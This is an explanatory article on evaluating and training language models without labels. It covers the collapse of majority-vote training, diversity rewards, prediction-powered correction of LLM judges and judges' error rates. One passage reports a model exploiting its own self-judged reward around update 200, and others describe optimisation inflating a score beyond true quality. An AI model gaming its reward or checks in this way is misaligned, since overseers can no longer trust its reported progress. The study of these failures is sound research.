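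They also compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence. All of them eventually failed, in different ways:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy fell gradually |
| Self-certainty (how far the token probabilities are from uniform) | Accuracy fell gradually |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Low entropy, measured in two ways | Answers filled with repeated text |

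The short and repetitive answers reflect the known biases of probability-based scores. Better settings delayed the collapse, but the most stable combination still failed after about 1,000 updates. Most of these tests used one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the timing varies between models. With majority voting, a Llama base model failed by update 40 and a Qwen base model by update 200.

### Keeping minority answers alive

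A model can lose useful answers long before its accuracy collapses. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measured this with *pass@1*, the accuracy of a single answer, and *pass@16*, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base without labels on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a US maths competition, and tested it on those and the 2025 problems. They compared TTRL, a widely used form of majority-vote training, with their own method, EVOL-RL.

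| Training | 2024, pass@1 | 2024, pass@16 | 2025, pass@1 | 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

After TTRL, both figures for 2024 are 16.7%, or five problems out of 30. The model solved the same five every time and never solved the others, although before training it could solve about ten at least once in 16 attempts. This also harms later training, because majority voting can recover from a wrong answer only if the model still sometimes produces the right one.

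EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but adds a reward for variety. Solutions that agree with the majority receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and those that disagree receive one between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, the reward is higher for solutions whose reasoning is less similar to the others', measured by the cosine of their embeddings. Two further changes discourage the model from concentrating too much probability on single tokens and let rare but highly rewarded solutions gain probability faster.

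In a run with 500 training problems, Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one minority answer was correct when the majority answer was wrong. Between updates 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL.

The reward for variety is only one cause of these gains. Training on the 30 competition problems without it still gave a pass@16 of 37.4% on the 2025 problems. Without the measure against overconfidence, pass@16 fell to 27.8%. With the 500 training problems, the variety reward mattered more.

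EVOL-RL also has no way to detect when the majority is wrong. A wrong majority answer always gets a higher reward than a correct minority one, so the method keeps the correct answer available but doesn't train the model to prefer it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes a similar point about TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers disappear from the vote but still bases its reward on the model's own answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proposes a reward that also measures how consistently the steps of a solution lead to its answer. This makes the reward harder to exploit, but a consistent solution can still be wrong.

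A more basic remedy is to base the reward on something the model can't change. He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 4 and 2. Each model judged whether its own expression reached the target, which is much easier than finding an expression that does. The judgements became less accurate at around update 200, as the model started to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. A calculator would be a safer judge of arithmetic. Few tasks outside maths and programming offer a check of this kind.

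### Monitoring with a score and training on it

A score can be good enough to monitor a system and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If a team scores one output for each of 1,000 inputs, the errors mostly cancel, and the average score is close to the average quality.

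Now suppose the system writes 16 outputs for each input and keeps the one with the highest score. The average score rises by 2.5 points, but only half of this rise comes from better quality. The other half is error, because the system is more likely to keep an output that the score overrates. Averaging over more inputs doesn't remove this error, since the selection favours overrated outputs on every input.

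Reranking still improves quality in this example, but by less than the score indicates. Training can have worse results than reranking because it can lead to outputs unlike any that researchers used to test the score. Agreement among 32 answers may track accuracy well in an ordinary model, but we can't infer that it does so in a model that answers 0 to everything. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training with correct answers. Once agreement is the reward, a team can no longer treat a rise in it as a sign of progress.

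Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting reference-free scores as diagnostic statistics instead of trying to maximise them. If researchers competed to get the best perplexity, for example, the language model used to compute it would win.

Teams that optimise for a score need to check the result with another score that is not closely related to it. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with a larger version of XCOMET than the one in AutoRank, and with GEMBA using a different judge model, but AutoRank still ranked it too high. Kocmi and colleagues point out that trained metrics often agree with one another, which limits how much combining them can correct. For majority-vote training, Shafayat and colleagues suggest a small set of problems with known answers that are never used in the reward. Accuracy on that set shows when to stop, even if the model's answers are still becoming more consistent.

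## Correcting a reference-free score with a small labelled sample

A team can use a small set of human labels both to detect that a score has gone wrong and to measure its average error, which the team can then subtract.

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of a system's 10,000 outputs. People label 200 of these, chosen at random, and pass 70% of them. The judge passes 82% of the same 200, so it overestimates the sample's pass rate by 12 percentage points. Subtracting those 12 points from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 68%.

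This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. If f is the score of an output and y is its human label, the estimate from N scored outputs, n of them labelled, is

estimate = (1/N) × [f₁ + … + f_N] + (1/n) × [(y₁ − f₁) + … + (yₙ − fₙ)]

The second part estimates the judge's average error, whatever its cause, so the corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

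### How much the judge adds

The 200 labels could also give an estimate without the judge, namely 70%. The judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. The approximate variance of the corrected estimate is

variance ≈ Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Suppose the judge and the people disagree on 18% of the labelled outputs:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 134 | 30 |
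| Judge fails | 6 | 30 |

The difference y − f is −1 for 30 of the 200 labelled outputs, +1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.166. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The 95% margin of error for the corrected estimate is 1.96 × √(0.16/10,000 + 0.166/200), or 5.7 points. With the labels alone, it is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 6.4 points. To reach 5.7 points without the judge, people would have to label about 50 more outputs.

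Scoring more outputs with the judge would hardly narrow the margin. It would still be 5.6 points with a million scores, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labelled outputs alone. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of the outputs and still scored 12 points too high, the margin would be 7.4 points. To avoid this, the team can multiply every judge score in the formula by a weight λ, estimated from the labelled outputs. A weight of 0 leaves the judge out, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the main example, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 68.7% and a margin of 5.3 points.

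With the best weight and many more scores than labels, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between score and label. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.9 saves 81%. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.55, so it saves about 30%. A score that is negatively correlated with quality can also help, because the weight can be negative. The alignment score in the DGrid audit, which had a correlation of −0.437 with quality, could in principle save about 19%.

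### Which translation scores save the most labels

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied this method to comparisons between translation systems. Here the label is the difference between two systems' human ratings on the same sentence, and the score is the difference between their automatic scores. The study used six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and at least 1,000 source texts.

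In repeated trials with 20 to 200 labelled texts and 800 unlabelled ones, 95% confidence intervals from the LLM judge GEMBA alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After correction with the labelled texts, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

The savings were small, however. This table shows the average share of human labels that the best score of each kind saved on five of the datasets.

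| Dataset | Best score with a reference | Best score without |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% (MetricX) | 10.1% (CometKiwi) |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% (MetricX) | 7.0% (UniTE) |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% (COMET) | 6.7% (CometKiwi) |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 14.9% (COMET) | 18.6% (CometKiwi) |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 9.6% (COMET) | 10.1% (CometKiwi) |

BLEU saved 1.3% on English to German and 0.3% on English to Chinese. Reference-free scores came first on both 2023 datasets, but those datasets also used a different kind of human rating from the 2022 ones, so the year may not explain the result.

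A score that ranks systems well can still save almost nothing, because errors on single sentences matter in a small labelled sample. On English to Chinese, a variant of BLEU called eBLEU had a system-level correlation of 0.91 with human ratings but saved only 1.1%.

The choice of which texts people rate can affect the variance of the corrected estimate more than the choice of metric. When people rated different texts for each system instead of the same ones, the variance rose by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Gao and colleagues also found that with 20 labels, a standard significance test gave false positives in 7% to 12% of simulations instead of the intended 5%, because so few labels can't give good estimates of the weight and the variances. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance alone would produce, kept the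 rate close to 5%.

### A limit on the saving

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half unless the judge is more accurate than the model it grades.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge makes as many errors as the model, so its errors can easily hide the model's. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer, and all of its errors are rejections of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and the squared correlation is 0.44, which gives a saving of 44%. If half of its errors are instead acceptances of wrong answers, the saving is only 20%.

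Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the limit allows. The limit matters most to developers testing a new model that may be better than any available judge. It does not apply to the judge in the main example, which is right 82% of the time while the system is right only 70% of the time, but that judge still saves less than a third of the labels.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

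For yes-or-no verdicts, an alternative is to estimate two error rates. The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs that the judge rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. If θ is the share of outputs that are bad, then

share rejected = catch rate × θ + false-alarm rate × (1 − θ)

In the labelled sample above, the judge rejects 30 of 60 bad outputs (50%) and 6 of 140 good ones (4.3%). It rejects 20% of all 10,000 outputs. Solving the equation gives θ = 34%, but people rejected only 30% of the labelled sample. *Maximum likelihood* takes both figures into account by finding the values of θ and the error rates that make all the data most probable. This gives θ = 31.3%, or a pass rate of 68.7%, the same as the weighted estimate.

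In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) add limits to this method. They use the labelled sample to calculate a range that contains each error rate with 75% probability, and allow only estimates inside those ranges. In the example, the catch rate would have to lie between about 43% and 57%. The estimate without limits is 53%, so the limits would not change it. They matter when a small sample would otherwise lead to an implausible error rate.

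The study tested this by estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, including prediction-powered ones, which makes the margin of error only about 5% narrower. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% for toxic comments and just over 30% for unsafe responses. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

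Limiting the error rates introduces some bias. If a fixed limit excludes the true error rate, collecting more data of both kinds does not remove the resulting error, so the method without limits eventually becomes more accurate. Shen and colleagues also show that when bad outputs are rare, it is more important to get the false-alarm rate right than the catch rate. If 5% of outputs are bad, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the catch rate. Their proofs cover fixed values for the error rates, not the ranges they use in practice.

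### Evaluating several models together

A team that is comparing several classifiers can use their scores to help evaluate one another. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, do this in three steps:

1. Every classifier gives each item a probability for each class. The method treats these probabilities as one point, so three classifiers that judge whether comments are toxic place each comment in a three-dimensional space.
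2. A statistical model learns where the points of each class tend to lie. It alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the regions, much like the model that merges noisy labelling rules for names.
3. The method draws likely labels for the unlabelled items and uses them, along with the real labels, to compute each classifier's accuracy or any other measure.

On five tasks involving hospital records, online comments and molecules, 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items were enough to estimate accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 points for the next best method. Averaged over four measures of performance, the error was 5.1 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone. This advantage shrinks with more labels. For accuracy, it fell from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 3.0-fold with 50 and 1.6-fold with 100. For text classifiers based on language models,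 the average improvement with 20 labels was 2.3-fold.

These gains are much larger than those from correcting a single judge, but they require items of the same class to have similar patterns of scores, which the simple correction does not. If every classifier confidently mistakes sarcastic insults for praise, those insults will have scores similar to those of harmless comments, and the method will probably label them harmless. Twenty labels may not include any sarcastic insults to correct this.

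### What the correction cannot repair

All of these methods estimate averages, so the 12-point correction doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. From the labelled sample, a team can infer that an output the judge passes has about an 82% chance of being good (134 out of 164), but not which outputs are bad. As with thresholded confidence, the total can be accurate even when some individual verdicts are wrong.

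The labelled outputs must also be a random sample of the outputs the estimate covers. Teams often break this rule by having people check only what the judge rejects. In the example, people would pass about 17% of the rejected outputs, all of which the judge scores as 0. The correction would therefore be +17 points, and the estimate would be 97% instead of 68%. Labelling more rejected outputs would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

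A team that wants extra labels for rejected outputs can sample passed and rejected outputs separately and weight each group's result by the group's size. The judge passes 80% of all outputs, of which 82% are good, and rejects 20%, of which 17% are good. The overall share of good outputs is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 17%, or about 69%.

Labels can also go out of date. Training a system to score higher with the judge can change the judge's errors, so the old correction may no longer apply. The estimator of entity-recognition quality trained on historical newspapers has the same problem with new kinds of document. Gao et al. and Shanmugam et al. both assume that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same source, and neither method can detect from scores alone when this stops being true.

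Correcting a suspected bias without labels is riskier still, because only labels can show whether the correction will help or hurt. LLM judges often favour long answers, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested removing the effect of length from their scores. On sets of seven answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the correction reduced the share of the top two answers that the method found from 0.58 to 0.52, because GPT-4 also ranked longer answers higher. It also hurt on summaries rated by people, where the better summaries tended to be longer, but helped on another dataset, where length was unrelated to quality.

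### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge that gives the same score every time still needs to be checked against labels. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small judges on 300 responses from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Each judge scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same responses.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over people's ratings |
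|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Labels could correct the excess but not the low correlations, so by the squared-correlation rule, these judges would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 8% and 12%.

Agreement between judges is no substitute for labels either. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) wanted a judge for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Five LLM judges, three of which could run locally on the university's computers, scored 1,200 responses for qualities such as correctness and safety. The researchers kept a local judge if, on at least four of seven qualities, its rankings agreed with those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol about as well as those two agreed with each other.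 Two local judges passed, each on six qualities.

The standard was not very demanding, since the rank correlation between Claude and GPT was only 0.58 for correctness and 0.34 for safety. The judges also differed widely in strictness. Their average correctness scores for one version of the coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, while no judge's average differed by more than 0.04 between the two versions being compared.

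The screening did find faults that a non-expert could recognise. One local judge, Granite, gave responses that ended in repeated or unrelated text almost the same relevance score as normal ones (0.98 against 0.99). Another, Gemma, failed to return 137 scores. When the researchers reran the local judges on the missing items, the same scores were missing again.

No dental hygiene expert has graded the responses, so DeShong and colleagues do not yet know whether any of the judges is accurate. On 400 of the responses, GPT-6.1 Sol reported 39 hallucinations that the other four judges did not. These may be real errors or false alarms. The researchers plan to include these responses in a later review by experts, who will not see the judges' scores.
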